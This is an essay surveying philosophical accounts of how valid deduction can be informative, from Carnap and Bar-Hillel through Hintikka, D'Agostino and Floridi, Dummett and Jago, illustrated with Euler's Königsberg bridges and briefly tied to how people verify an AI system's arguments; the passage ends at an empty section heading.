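# How deduction can be informative, and what that means for verifying AI reasoning

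## Why a valid inference seems to tell us nothing new

Deduction is reasoning in which the truth of the starting points (the premises) guarantees the truth of the result (the conclusion). An inference with this guarantee is valid. For example, if all dogs are animals and Fido is a dog, then Fido is an animal, and nothing we learn about Fido could make the conclusion false while both premises are true. Induction lacks this guarantee. Seeing a thousand white swans makes it more likely that the next one is white, but it could still be black. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so an inference can be valid even if its premises and conclusion are absurd. Dutilh Novaes gives the example in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* that if all cows are blue, and every blue thing is stone, then all cows are stone.

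A proof must be valid, but it must also let a reader see why the conclusion has to hold. It does this through a sequence of steps, each following from the premises or from earlier steps. Dutilh Novaes illustrates the difference between validity and proof with Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved at great length in the 1990s. If someone wrote down the axioms of arithmetic and then the theorem on the next line, the inference would never lead from truth to falsehood, so it would be valid. But nobody would accept it as a proof, because it doesn't show why the theorem is true.

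A much smaller piece of mathematics makes a better example. Eighteenth-century Königsberg, in Prussia, lay around a branching river, with seven bridges joining its four areas of land. People wondered whether anyone could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. In 1736 Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could. So anyone who has crossed all seven bridges in a single walk has crossed at least one of them twice, even if nobody noticed.

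In the paper that Barnett (2005) reproduces in English in *Early Writings on Graph Theory*, Euler rejects listing every route as too laborious for seven bridges and impossible for larger problems. He was right, since seven bridges have 5,040 possible orders, and the fifteen bridges of another example in the paper have about 1.3 trillion. Instead, he labels the island A and the other areas B, C and D, and writes a walk as the string of areas it passes through, so that ABD is a walk from A to B and on to D. Five bridges lead to the island. A visit to it in the middle of the walk uses two of them, one to arrive and one to leave, and a visit at the start or end uses one, so five bridges require at least three visits. Three bridges lead to each of the other areas, so each needs at least two visits. The string therefore needs at least nine letters, but a walk with seven crossings has only eight.

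The people of Königsberg knew where their bridges were, which is all this argument needs. Yet Euler reported that some of them thought the walk impossible and others were in doubt. Brian Hopkins and Robin Wilson, in a history of the problem that Kraft reprints in *Das Problem der Königsberger Brücken*, quote the mayor of Danzig writing to ask Euler for the solution "together with a proof", and Euler replying that the solution rested "on reason alone". Without any survey or new observation, people learned something about their own town from Euler, who was in St Petersburg and had only a sketch of it.

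### What a sentence rules out

The standard theory of information for sentences makes it look impossible for a valid inference to tell us anything new. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) treats the information in a sentence as the set of possible situations it rules out. "It will rain or it won't" rules out nothing, while "it will rain at noon" rules out a good deal. The paper's example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so it has 64 possible results. "The first is a young male and the second a young female" fits four of them and rules out the other 60.

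The theory has two ways of turning this into a number. Write Pr(P) for the probability of a sentence P before any evidence comes in. Then:

CONT(P) = 1 − Pr(P)

INF(P) = −log Pr(P)

With logarithms to base 2, INF is measured in bits. If the 64 census results are equally likely, the sentence about the young male and the young female has probability 4/64. Its CONT, the share of possibilities it rules out, is therefore about 0.94, and its INF is 4 bits, one for each of the four yes-or-no facts it settles. INF is easier to add up than CONT. For example, "the first is male" and "the second is young" have an INF of one bit each and two bits together, whereas each has a CONT of 0.5 and the pair has a CONT of only 0.75.

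A small inference about a walker in Königsberg has two premises, that she crossed the Green Bridge or the Honey Bridge (perhaps both) and that she did not cross the Green Bridge. The conclusion is that she crossed the Honey Bridge. The inference uses two basic sentences, each true or false, so there are four possible situations.

| Situation | Crossed Green | Crossed Honey | Premise: Green or Honey | Premise: not Green | Conclusion: Honey | If both premises, then conclusion |
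|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | yes | no | true | false | false | true |
| 3 | no | yes | true | true | true | true |
| 4 | no | no | false | true | false | true |

The first premise rules out situation 4 and the second rules out 1 and 2, which leaves only situation 3. If each situation has a probability of 1/4, the premises together have a CONT of 3/4 and an INF of 2 bits. The conclusion has a CONT of 1/2 and an INF of 1 bit, because it rules out situations 2 and 4. The premises already rule out both.

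The same is true of every valid inference. If a conclusion ruled out a situation that its premises left open, the premises would all be true in that situation and the conclusion false, so the inference would be invalid. The last column of the table states the whole inference as one sentence, "if both premises, then the conclusion", which is true in every row. Such a sentence is a logical truth, or tautology. Its probability is 1, so its CONT is 1 − 1 = 0 and its INF is −log 1 = 0. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) point out in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* that a conclusion follows from a finite set of premises in classical logic only if the matching "if … then" sentence is a tautology. Since tautologies carry no information, no deduction can add any.

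Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew what they were committing themselves to. They announced near the start that "17 × 19 = 323" would carry zero semantic information, and that the theorem about the three medians of a triangle meeting at a point would carry zero relative to Euclid's axioms. Relative to a map of Königsberg, Euler's result carries zero too. (At the other end of the scale a contradiction rules out every situation and gets the top score. They accepted that as well, remarking that such a sentence is "too informative to be true".)

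### The scandal of deduction

*Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators* (D'Agostino 2014) quotes a dilemma from the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. An inference is invalid if its conclusion is not in the premises, and useless if its conclusion is no different from them. A conclusion cannot be in the premises and also be new, and "hence inferences cannot be both valid and useful." D'Agostino thinks the argument confuses what follows from the premises with what a person who holds them already holds. A conclusion can be true in every situation where the premises are true without that person already holding it. That seems right, though it leaves open what it means for a person to hold a conclusion.

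The logician Jaakko Hintikka gave the problem its name in 1973. C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka replied that there was "an equally disquieting scandal of deduction". He thought any clever freshman who was told that logical truths are empty could ask how deduction gives us new information, as it must in some sense if logic and mathematics are to have a point. Hintikka also objected to the way semantic information was measured. In first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", no general procedure decides which sentences are logical truths, so people have no general method for working out how much semantic information they have. He found such a measure "well-nigh absurd". He devised a quantity called surface information to measure the information people actually possess, as opposed to what is potentially available to them. The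 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) calls this attempt "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful".

Carl Hempel gave an easy explanation of the novelty in 1945, in a passage that D'Agostino and Floridi quote. He said that a theorem asserts nothing beyond its postulates, though it may be "psychologically new" to someone who had not realised what the postulates committed them to. Ludwig Wittgenstein blamed the notation, and held that in a suitable one people could recognise a logical truth by mere inspection. The table above is such a notation, and it works well with four rows. But the number of rows doubles with each additional basic sentence, so seven sentences need 128 rows and a hundred need about 10³⁰. Filling in the table is itself the work of finding out whether the conclusion follows. Hempel's explanation has a different weakness.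 Euler's correspondents, and Euler himself until he found the proof, were all missing the same thing, and calling that gap "psychological" does not explain it.

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, described the puzzle as a conflict between validity and usefulness. In a 1973 essay, quoted in Pinto's *The Justification of Deduction* (2001), he wrote that deduction is legitimate only if recognising the premises as true already accomplishes whatever is needed to recognise the conclusion as true, yet it is useful only if people can recognise the premises as true without having recognised the conclusion. Dummett did not think these requirements contradict each other outright, but he called it "a delicate matter" to describe the link between premises and conclusion so that both are met.

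We can easily see how deduction helps a single person. If one friend says that the walker took the Green Bridge or the Honey Bridge, and another says that she was never on the Green Bridge, the listener can infer that she took the Honey Bridge. As Dummett insists in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, it is harder to explain how deduction adds to what people know collectively. If recognising the premises always amounted to recognising the conclusion, then everyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory would already have recognised all its theorems, and there would be "no discoveries for mathematicians to make". In one of his examples, the bridges of Königsberg, observations can establish that someone crossed every bridge without anyone having observed her cross one twice, and Euler's proof shows that she must have done so.

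Dummett rejects the natural reply that each step of a proof is trivial and the surprise comes from putting many steps together. He compares deduction to a child's growth. A son cannot overtake his mother in height in a day, but he can in a year, and only because he grows a little each day. Pinto explains that if every step has length zero, a thousand steps cover no distance. Dutilh Novaes writes that single steps are "not very informative" while long chains of them can be. On Dummett's argument, this can be right only if "not very informative" still means slightly informative.

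The argument is convincing, but it does not show where the distance between premises and conclusion lies. A schoolchild could follow each step of Euler's proof. The hard part was surely thinking of writing the walk as a string of letters. Dummett's own solution, which depends on a gap between a statement's truth and people's means of recognising it, also has to account for that kind of difficulty.

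### The reasoner who knows every consequence

None of this is a problem for a logically omniscient agent, which knows every logical consequence of whatever it knows. Such an agent would know Euler's result as soon as it knew the map of Königsberg, and all the theorems of a set of axioms as soon as it knew the axioms. Carnap and Bar-Hillel used an agent of this kind to explain what their theory measures. Their "ideal" receiver has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and instantly draws every consequence of its empirical knowledge. Semantic information is what a sentence would add to this receiver's knowledge. A theorem would add nothing, so zero is the correct score for that receiver.

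Carnap and Bar-Hillel compared the ideal receiver to the ideal gas of physics, which is useful even though no actual gas matches it. But the ideal gas law describes the air in a room fairly well, while the ideal receiver is a poor model of a living mathematician because it already knows all the mathematics nobody has discovered yet. Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged this limit. They said that in some other good sense of "information", the amount of information in "17 × 19 = 323" need not be zero, and might be rather high for some people. They did not offer a theory of that other sense, and resolving the scandal of deduction requires one.

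Suppose an AI system derives a conclusion from premises that people already accept, and tells them the conclusion. If the derivation is valid, the conclusion rules out nothing that the premises had left open, so a logically omniscient audience would learn nothing from it. Actual people don't know that the derivation is valid. For all they know, the system made a mistake and the conclusion is false even though every premise is true. If they see only the premises and the conclusion, they may be unable to tell whether this has happened. Until they check, they are relying on the system's word, much like the reader of the one-line proof of Fermat's last theorem.

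Here, the prover is the person or system that offers a conclusion and an argument for it, and the verifier is the person or program that decides whether to accept it, usually with far less computing power. Oversight is broader and means people following an AI system's conclusions and actions closely enough to catch and correct its mistakes. The difficulty of the verifier's part in this depends heavily on what the prover provides. A verifier in Königsberg who is told only that no such walk exists, and who thinks of no cleverer method, has to check 5,040 orders of bridges, but one who is given Euler's argument only has to count some bridges and add four small numbers.

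## New objects and temporary assumptions as sources of information

Hintikka looked to geometry for the missing sense of "information". To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, a geometer extends one side and draws a line parallel to another. The proof needs both extra lines, though neither is part of the triangle. Immanuel Kant used this proof to show that mathematicians go beyond the concepts they start with. *The Principle of Analyticity of Logic* (Larese, 2019) explains how Hintikka turned Kant's thought into a claim about logic. Hintikka called a step of reasoning analytic if it only examines the individuals that the premises are already about, and synthetic if it brings in new ones. An individual can be a person, a number, a point or anything else we can reason about. In Hintikka's view, some deductions are informative because they bring in new individuals.

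Family relations give a small example. Suppose that three rules hold:

1. Every grandchild of a person is a child of one of that person's children.
2. A person's sister is an aunt of that person's children.
3. A person's aunt is a great-aunt of that person's children.

It follows that a person's sister is a great-aunt of that person's grandchildren. To prove it, take Ada, her brother Ben and Ben's grandchild Cleo. By the first rule, Ben has a child, call him Dan, who is Cleo's parent. By the second rule, Ada is Dan's aunt, and by the third, she is Cleo's great-aunt. Each rule is about three people, and so is the conclusion, but the proof needs four because it considers Dan together with Ada, Ben and Cleo.

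Counting individuals can be harder than this. Larese's example has points joined by red, green and blue arrows. Wherever a red arrow runs from one point to another, a green arrow runs from the first point to a point in between, and another green arrow runs from there to the second. Each green arrow likewise has a point in between, reached and left by blue arrows. Ink spreads along blue arrows, and it follows that it also spreads along red ones. Larese's proof uses five points at once, although no premise is about more than three. But one can first prove that ink spreads along green arrows, then use that result to prove the same for red. Each step needs at most three points at a time, so the inference doesn't require five. The proof in the family example can't be split this way to reduce the number of individuals it needs.

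### Describing a world one layer at a time

Carnap described a possible world by listing every fact about every individual by name, as the census example does. Hintikka objected that anyone who writes such a list must already know which individuals exist, and finding that out is part of the work of science. He instead limited the descriptions by depth. The words "every" and "some" are quantifiers, and the depth of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. "Someone is married" has depth 1. "Everyone admires someone" has depth 2, because the "someone" can be different for each person. A constituent describes a kind of world as completely as a given depth allows.

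If the only property in the language is "married", there are three constituents of depth 1: everyone is married, nobody is, or some people are and some aren't. (This assumes that at least one person exists.)

Relations greatly increase the number of constituents. If the language has only the relation "admires" and the depth is 2, three yes-or-no facts describe any person in relation to Ada: whether Ada admires them, whether they admire Ada, and whether they admire themselves. That makes eight kinds of people. A description of Ada records whether she admires herself and which of the eight kinds exist, so there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 possible descriptions of her. A constituent records whether anyone fits each of the 512 descriptions, so there are 2⁵¹² constituents, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Larese (2023), in *Hintikka's conception of syntheticity as the introduction of new individuals*, quotes the same figure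 from the logician Lampert. With one more layer of quantifiers, the number of constituents is so large that writing down how many digits it has would itself take about ten billion digits.

A sentence leaves some constituents open and rules out the others, just as it does with possible situations. Unlike possible situations, however, some constituents describe worlds that could not exist. If a constituent includes a person who admires everybody and also a person with no admirers, comparing the two parts exposes the contradiction. Hintikka called constituents trivially inconsistent when the contradiction is this easy to see.

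Other descriptions pass every check at their own depth and fail only when someone adds detail. For example, a description of depth 3 might respect all three family rules but include a trio like Ada, Ben and Cleo in which Ada is not Cleo's great-aunt. Every group of three people in it can look consistent. At depth 4, though, the description has to include Dan together with the other three. He would be Ada's nephew and Cleo's parent, which would make Ada Cleo's great-aunt and contradict the description.

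Hintikka's general method repeats this kind of step. It replaces a constituent with all the constituents one layer deeper that fill in its details, and removes the trivially inconsistent ones. If none are left, the original constituent was inconsistent. Hintikka proved that every inconsistent constituent disappears after some finite number of extra layers. But no general procedure can compute that number in advance, because such a procedure could be used to decide which sentences of first-order logic are logical truths, which is impossible. To test whether a conclusion follows from a premise, the method deepens both until every surviving constituent of the premise is also a constituent of the conclusion. The number of extra layers this takes is the inference's degree of syntheticity.

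Hintikka defined two measures of information on this basis. Both use the formulas for CONT and INF, but they distribute probability over different constituents. Depth information assigns probability only to consistent constituents. This is Hintikka's version of semantic information, and no proof can increase it. Surface information assigns probability to every constituent that is not trivially inconsistent at the depth in question. When a proof shows that one of these is inconsistent, its probability passes to the most closely related constituents that remain.

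For example, suppose that sixteen constituents share the probability equally and that the premises leave four of them open. The premises have a probability of 4/16 and a surface information of 2 bits. If a proof shows that two of the four are impossible, and their shares pass to constituents outside the four, the probability of the premises falls to 2/16 and their surface information rises to 3 bits. If no other constituents are contradictory, the depth information of the premises was already 3 bits before the proof. In general, surface information approaches depth information as more layers are added. A person could in principle calculate surface information at any given layer, but no procedure calculates depth information for every sentence.

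This is an attractive answer to the scandal of deduction. Someone who accepts the family rules but hasn't thought of Dan treats a certain kind of family as possible when it isn't. Anyone who follows the proof can rule out that kind of family.

### What Hintikka's measure leaves out

The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson objected in 2008 that surface information measures only some of the deductions in first-order logic. It doesn't measure deductions in propositional logic, which joins whole sentences with words like "and", "or" and "if", or in monadic logic, which has quantifiers and properties, such as "married", but no relations. Every constituent in these two logics is consistent, so a proof has none to strike out and the surface information never grows. The inference about the Green Bridge and the Honey Bridge therefore scores zero, which seems reasonable. But a propositional inference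 with a hundred basic sentences also scores zero, even though its truth table is too large for anyone to fill in. Larese finds this no less counterintuitive than the scandal that Hintikka wanted to remove.

Hintikka thought propositional logic was trivial because a mechanical method, such as filling in a truth table, always settles whether a conclusion follows. He had rejected semantic information for first-order logic because people have no method of finding out how much of it they possess. D'Agostino and Floridi argue that a similar objection applies to propositional logic. A method exists there, but the problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect every method to take impossibly long on some inputs. People therefore can't always calculate the information in practice, which is nearly as serious a problem as having no method at all.

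There are also problems with how Hintikka counts individuals. Larese points out that two equivalent sentences can get different counts. "Everyone is tired and everyone is hungry" has depth 1 because its two quantifiers are side by side. "For every person and every person, the first is tired and the second is hungry" means the same thing but has depth 2, because one quantifier is inside the other. Hintikka's favourite test for a synthetic proof also treats any individual in the conclusion as already given. One of Larese's examples, put in terms of parents, shows why this is odd. If everyone has a parent, then everyone has a parent who has a parent. The premise relates two people and the conclusion three, so whoever makes the inference has to bring in the third. But the inference counts as analytic because the third person appears in the conclusion.

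Sagüillo (2014), in *Hintikka on Information and Deduction*, objects that mathematicians do not survey constituents. They draw out what the premises contain, which he considers a different activity from looking for conflicts between true premises and a false conclusion. He is surely right about what mathematicians do, and nobody is going to work through 10¹⁵⁴ descriptions. But the objection isn't decisive, because a measure of what a proof achieves need not describe how anyone finds the proof.

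I take the first objection to be the most damaging.

The problem Sequoiah-Grayson raises leaves a whole branch of logic without any measure of information, while the other objections mostly concern details that a better definition could fix. None of them refutes Hintikka's basic idea, because anyone who proves the result about great-aunts has to think of Dan, whatever they think of constituents. Nor do they refute his ideas that deductions can be informative to different degrees and that a useful measure of information is one that people can calculate.

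### Supposing something and taking it back

D'Agostino and Floridi begin with propositional logic, where Hintikka found no information to measure. They ask what a reasoner can infer from the information it already has. A reasoner may accept a sentence as true, accept it as false, or do neither. For example, someone can know that the walker crossed the Green Bridge or the Honey Bridge without knowing which.

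Some rules of inference use only information in hand:

- From "P or Q" and "not P", infer Q.
- From "if P then Q" and P, infer Q.
- From "if P then Q" and "not Q", infer "not P".
- From "P and Q", infer P.

D'Agostino and Floridi compare these inferences to the easy moves in a sudoku, where the numbers already on the grid leave only one option for a square.

Other rules let the reasoner temporarily assume something that the premises don't contain. To prove "if P then Q", for instance, one assumes P, derives Q, and then discharges the assumption, which means the result no longer depends on it. To prove "not P", one assumes P and derives a contradiction. D'Agostino and Floridi call such a temporary assumption virtual information, after the virtual particles of physics, which appear out of nothing and quickly vanish.

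They also offer a geometrical comparison. Two triangles that are mirror images may have the same sides and angles, but nobody can slide one onto the other without lifting it off the page. The inhabitants of a flat world could still prove that the triangles match by imagining a third dimension, turning one triangle over in it, and returning it to the plane. Their proof would use a dimension outside their world to establish a fact about that world.

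Their main example has the premises "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R", and the conclusion R. Let P mean that the walker crossed the Green Bridge, Q that she crossed the Honey Bridge, and R that she set foot on the island, which both bridges lead to. R obviously follows, but the rules in the list above can't derive it, because using an "or" or an "if" requires a second piece of information, such as "not P", which the reasoner doesn't have. Rules that build longer sentences out of shorter ones don't help either. The reasoner has to suppose P, and then suppose not-P.

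| | Suppose P | Suppose not-P |
|---|---|---|
| First step | R, from "if P then R" | Q, from "P or Q" |
| Second step | none needed | R, from "if Q then R" |

Either P or not-P must be true, and R follows in both columns. The reasoner can therefore conclude R from the premises alone, without finding out which column describes the actual walk.

A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque also needs one temporary assumption. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Baldi and Hosni (2022) report in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability* that over 80% of people get this wrong, most of them by choosing "cannot be determined". The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

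This fits the idea that going beyond the information in hand takes extra effort, which people often don't make. It is weak evidence for anything more, because the puzzle draws attention to the missing fact about Anne, and one puzzle can't show whether a second assumption inside the first would make the reasoning even harder.

### How depth works and what it costs

D'Agostino and Floridi use temporary assumptions to build a series of logics, one for each whole number k. At depth 0, a proof may use only the rules for information in hand. At depth k, for k of 1 or more, a proof may also add a sentence S whenever some basic sentence P meets two conditions:

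- S follows at depth k − 1 from the lines so far together with P.
- S follows at depth k − 1 from the lines so far together with not-P.

The number k therefore limits how many temporary assumptions can be in force at once, but a proof can use any number of them one after another. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, describe the same limit in terms of bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. Each temporary assumption is an application of that principle, and depth is the number of nested applications.

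The inference about the island has depth 1. For an example of depth 2, suppose that the walker was late for dinner if she crossed both the Green Bridge and the Honey Bridge, late if she crossed only the Green, late if she crossed only the Honey, and late if she crossed neither. It follows that she was late. But assuming that she crossed the Green Bridge is not enough to show this, because two of the premises still depend on the Honey Bridge. The reasoner has to make a second assumption while keeping the first. The four combinations are the rows of a truth table, and with k nested assumptions there can be 2ᵏ of them.

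For every fixed k, the number of steps a computer needs to decide whether a conclusion follows at depth k grows no faster than a power of the problem's length. If n is the total number of symbols in the premises and the conclusion, D'Agostino and Floridi give the bound as O(n^(2k+2)), ignoring constant factors. The bound is n² at depth 0, and each further level multiplies it by another n², roughly because the computer may have to try up to n basic sentences as assumptions and go through them all again each time it derives something new. The table shows the bound for a problem of 100 symbols.

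| Depth | Bound on steps, ignoring constants | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁴ | 0.01 milliseconds |
| 1 | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 10¹² | about 17 minutes |
| 3 | 10¹⁶ | about 116 days |

These are upper limits, which means that some method never exceeds them. Many problems will take far less. The limits don't show that every problem at depth 3 is hard, or that nobody will find a faster method.

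Each logic in the series proves everything that the one before it proves, and more. Every valid propositional inference appears at some depth, so the limit of the series is full propositional logic. No fixed k is enough for all of it, and in the limit the bound becomes exponential. D'Agostino and Floridi use the series to answer the scandal of deduction. In their account, an inference at depth 0 is uninformative because it only spells out what the reasoner already holds. An inference that needs depth 1 or more is informative, and the more depth it needs, the more informative it is.

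### Long proofs and deep proofs

Depth 0 has no logical truths, because a logical truth follows from no premises, and a reasoner with no information has nothing to apply the rules to. Even "she crossed the Honey Bridge or she didn't" requires a temporary assumption, so it belongs at depth 1. This is awkward for a theory of information, since nobody learns anything from that sentence.

D'Agostino and Floridi reply that ordinary reasoning makes no use of tautologies, and that some tautologies are easy to prove even though the proof needs an assumption. In their view, difficulty belongs to whole classes of problems and not to single examples. This is a good defence of the link between depth and computing cost. It does less for the link between depth and information, because it concedes that a particular inference at depth 1 can be as dull as any at depth 0. (There is also a small technical embarrassment.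 Their original rules could not derive P from "P or P" without a temporary assumption, so they had to propose a special rule or a way of tidying up the premises first.)

Long proofs are a more serious problem. Suppose the premises are P₁, "if P₁ then P₂", "if P₂ then P₃", and so on for a million steps, and the conclusion is the last sentence in the chain. Every step uses only information already available, so the proof has depth 0 and counts as uninformative. Yet reading it would take almost a year at ten seconds a step and eight hours a day, and no person could follow it reliably to the end.

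A theorem in the same paper makes this less strange. If depth-0 reasoning can't find a contradiction in the premises, then any conclusion reachable at depth 0 has a proof that uses only the component sentences of the premises and the conclusion. Such a proof need not derive any component twice, so if it needs a million steps, the premises must have about a million parts. Someone who could not follow the proof could not have taken in the premises either.

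But the premises might be stored in a database that its owner has every reason to trust, and the owner could still be surprised to learn that the conclusion is true. Dummett's comparison with a growing child applies here too, because if each of a million steps adds nothing, together they cannot explain what the owner learned.

Depth and length are different kinds of difficulty. Depth is the number of suppositions a reader has to keep in mind at once, and length is the number of steps. The argument about the late walker is short but has depth 2, while the chain of a million steps has depth 0. A proof with a thousand temporary assumptions has only depth 1 if each is discharged before the next is made. *Tractable Depth-Bounded Approximations to FDE*, a later paper in the same research programme, links the difficulty of an inference to how many times a reasoner has to use virtual information.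 That is a sensible measure, but it differs from how deeply the assumptions are nested. Any realistic estimate of how hard a proof is to follow would have to include both depth and length.

### Bringing the objects back

Temporary assumptions explain how propositional logic can be informative, but Dan is a new person rather than a temporary assumption. D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2021), in *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-order Logic*, extend the series to first-order logic and combine new objects with temporary assumptions. Only one rule in their system discharges assumptions, the rule for supposing P and then not-P, and its nesting again measures depth.

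They also replace Hintikka's way of counting individuals. As Larese explains, they rewrite each premise with all its quantifiers at the front and as few variables as possible, giving each "some" its own variable. The number of different variables is the number of individuals the premises supply. A proof is analytic only if it uses no more individuals than that and makes no temporary assumptions. "Everyone has a parent" supplies two people, so a proof that everyone has a parent who has a parent now counts as synthetic, as it should. "Everyone is tired and everyone is hungry" supplies one person however one writes it.

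The new count doesn't always agree with Hintikka's. In the family example, the three rules share three variables for "every", and the child in the first rule needs a fourth. The rules supply four people, so by this count Dan is not new. This seems defensible, since the first rule guarantees that somebody like Dan exists. The disagreement also shows that "the individuals the premises are about" has no single obvious meaning.

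*Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) adds an account of what "every" and "some" mean in terms of the information a reasoner holds. Each logic in the 2021 series is decidable, so a computer can always settle whether a conclusion follows at that level. Because first-order logic as a whole is undecidable, no general procedure can determine how far up the series a reasoner should go before giving up on a conclusion. Hintikka met the same obstacle with his layers.

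## What deduction gives a reasoner with limited time and concepts

Hintikka, D'Agostino and Floridi all measured a feature of the proof, either the objects it introduces or the assumptions it nests. Other philosophers ask what the person who follows the proof was missing beforehand.

Hempel's *Geometry and Empirical Science* (1945) gives the most modest answer, that a theorem is only "psychologically new". Hempel illustrated this with a simple deduction from "this figure is a right triangle" to "this figure is a triangle", which plainly repeats part of the premise. He thought every deduction repeats content from its premises in this way.

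Another of his examples makes this harder to accept. To prove that the three medians of a triangle meet at a point, geometers draw two of them and assume that they cross inside the triangle. Hempel points out that this assumption doesn't follow from Euclid's postulates, and that the proof needs extra postulates about the order of points on a line. So people who accepted Euclid's postulates could wrongly believe that the postulates implied the theorem. Perhaps these people lacked only awareness of what their postulates implied, but Hempel doesn't explain why they could see some implications at a glance while others took mathematicians centuries to sort out.

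### Seeing a pattern or forming a concept

Dummett explains the difference by separating direct from indirect ways of verifying a statement. The direct way follows the statement's structure. To verify "6 is even and perfect", for instance, we check each half and put the results together. Euler found an indirect way to verify that every walk over all seven bridges crosses some bridge twice. To verify this directly, we would go through all the possible walks.

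Pinto illustrates what this adds with detectors that can't count crossings but signal when someone has crossed all seven bridges in one unbroken walk. Anyone who knows Euler's proof can tell from the signal that the walker crossed some bridge twice. For Dummett, a deduction is more fruitful the further its method departs from the direct way of establishing its conclusion. There is almost no departure in "6 is even and a multiple of 3", but a large one in an unexpected proof like Euler's.

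Euler noticed a pattern when he saw the walk as a string of letters. Dummett insists that such patterns are in our judgements before anyone notices them. He needs this because a proof that changed the meaning of its sentences along the way could not guarantee that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Pinto objects that this secures validity but leaves Dummett almost unable to explain why deduction is fruitful. If people need no new concepts to follow a proof, they gain only a better command of the concepts they had, which seems close to Hempel's view. Dummett may have a reply. Cozzo (2024), in *Dummett, Analytic and Synthetic Deductions*, finds in Dummett's works a distinction between deductions that people can recognise as valid just by grasping the concepts involved and deductions that require going beyond those concepts. But where the line falls depends on the theory of meaning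 one adopts.

Wittgenstein held that proofs form new concepts, which Dummett had to deny. Dummett at first read this as "radical conventionalism", the view that people may simply decide which statements count as necessary. He later offered a milder reading but found it banal. A theorem about ellipses may give us a new test for whether a curve is an ellipse, but if we apply both tests correctly, they always agree, so the concept hasn't changed in any interesting way.

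In *Wittgenstein, Peirce, and paradoxes of mathematical proof*, Koshkin defends a version of Wittgenstein's view. He thinks its real target is "conceptual omniscience", the assumption that the content of every concept is complete before anyone proves anything with it. He borrows the American logician C. S. Peirce's distinction between corollarial proofs, which are routine and draw only on what the definitions already provide, and theorematic proofs, which bring in a "foreign idea", use it, and drop it before the conclusion. Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, for example, relies on elliptic curves and modular forms, although the theorem mentions only powers of whole numbers.

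Koshkin also gives an example in which a concept changed while its formal definition stayed the same. Karl Weierstrass described a curve that is continuous everywhere but has no definite slope at any point. The curve satisfied Augustin-Louis Cauchy's existing definition of continuity, yet it changed how mathematicians understood continuity.

This is convincing as history, but it covers only some proofs. Koshkin concedes that routine calculation involves hardly any conceptual change, and that Wittgenstein was wrong to treat every proof as theorematic. He also admits that the account raises the opposite puzzle. If proofs keep changing our concepts, it's hard to see why their results fit so well with how we used those concepts before. For example, Euler's 1736 proof about the bridges of Königsberg presumably didn't change what people there meant by "bridge".

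### Situations that are impossible but not obviously so

In *The Content of Deduction*, Jago (2011) keeps Carnap and Bar-Hillel's idea that information rules out situations, but he also counts some impossible situations. No logically possible situation makes the premises of a valid inference true and its conclusion false, so the inference can rule something out only if impossible situations count. Jago can't include all of them. He wants to count those that someone could seriously imagine, such as a walk through Königsberg that crosses each bridge once, and leave out open contradictions that nobody could, such as a walker who both crossed the Green Bridge and didn't.

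He considers two existing kinds of impossible situation and rejects both. Some logicians use models in which a sentence can be both true and false. In these models, the step from P and "if P then Q" to Q is informative but the step from P and Q to "P and Q" is not, although the two are about equally trivial. Worse, every impossible situation these logicians can offer for a valid inference contains an open contradiction.

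Hintikka and Veikko Rantala proposed models in which "every" and "some" work like draws from an urn whose contents may change between draws. If the changes start late enough, they make no difference to sentences with only a few nested quantifiers, so the model looks normal to a reasoner who can't handle more. Jago replies with the case of Anna, who skilfully proves a theorem using only sentences whose quantifiers are nested at most, say, three deep. Her proof shows that she can handle that depth. On the urn approach, she has therefore ruled out every situation that goes wrong at that depth, including all those in which her theorem is false, so she learned nothing from her proof.

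Jago has to say where "obviously impossible" ends. If a situation is obviously impossible, then one whose contradiction takes a single extra step to expose seems obviously impossible too. Repeated often enough, this reasoning makes every contradiction obvious, which brings back the reasoner who knows every consequence. Jago compares this to the ancient paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. He concludes that the boundary is vague, so some deductions are clearly informative, some clearly aren't, and for others there is no definite answer. That is believable, since most ordinary words have vague boundaries, but it's less useful to someone who has to decide which steps of a proof to write out.

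*Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction* (Panahy, 2023) explains a later version by Berto and Jago, in which the obviousness of an inference depends on how many steps it takes to reach a contradiction from the premises and the denial of the conclusion. Suppose the walker set foot on the island if she crossed the Green Bridge, and she did cross it. Now imagine she never set foot on the island. For the "if" sentence to be true, either she didn't cross the bridge or she did reach the island, and each option openly contradicts something we have supposed. The contradiction is one step away, so the inference is trivial. A more complex argument may take many steps before every branch ends in a contradiction.

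In this system, a series of trivial steps can lead to a conclusion that isn't trivial. A may follow trivially from some premises, and B trivially from the premises and A, without B following trivially from the premises alone. The measure works less well for the chain of a million "if" sentences, which has depth 0 for D'Agostino and Floridi. Each layer can split the chain into two halves, so about twenty layers are enough to reach an explicit contradiction. That number hardly reflects the work of reading a million steps.

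Panahy objects that the distance depends only on logical complexity and ignores the rest of an argument's content. An inference about bridges gets the same distance as an inference about modular forms if the two have the same logical structure. Koshkin raises the more basic objection that a reasoner can't list the situations a proof will rule out without already having the concepts to describe them, and some of those concepts may come into existence only with the proof.

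### Procedures and their outputs

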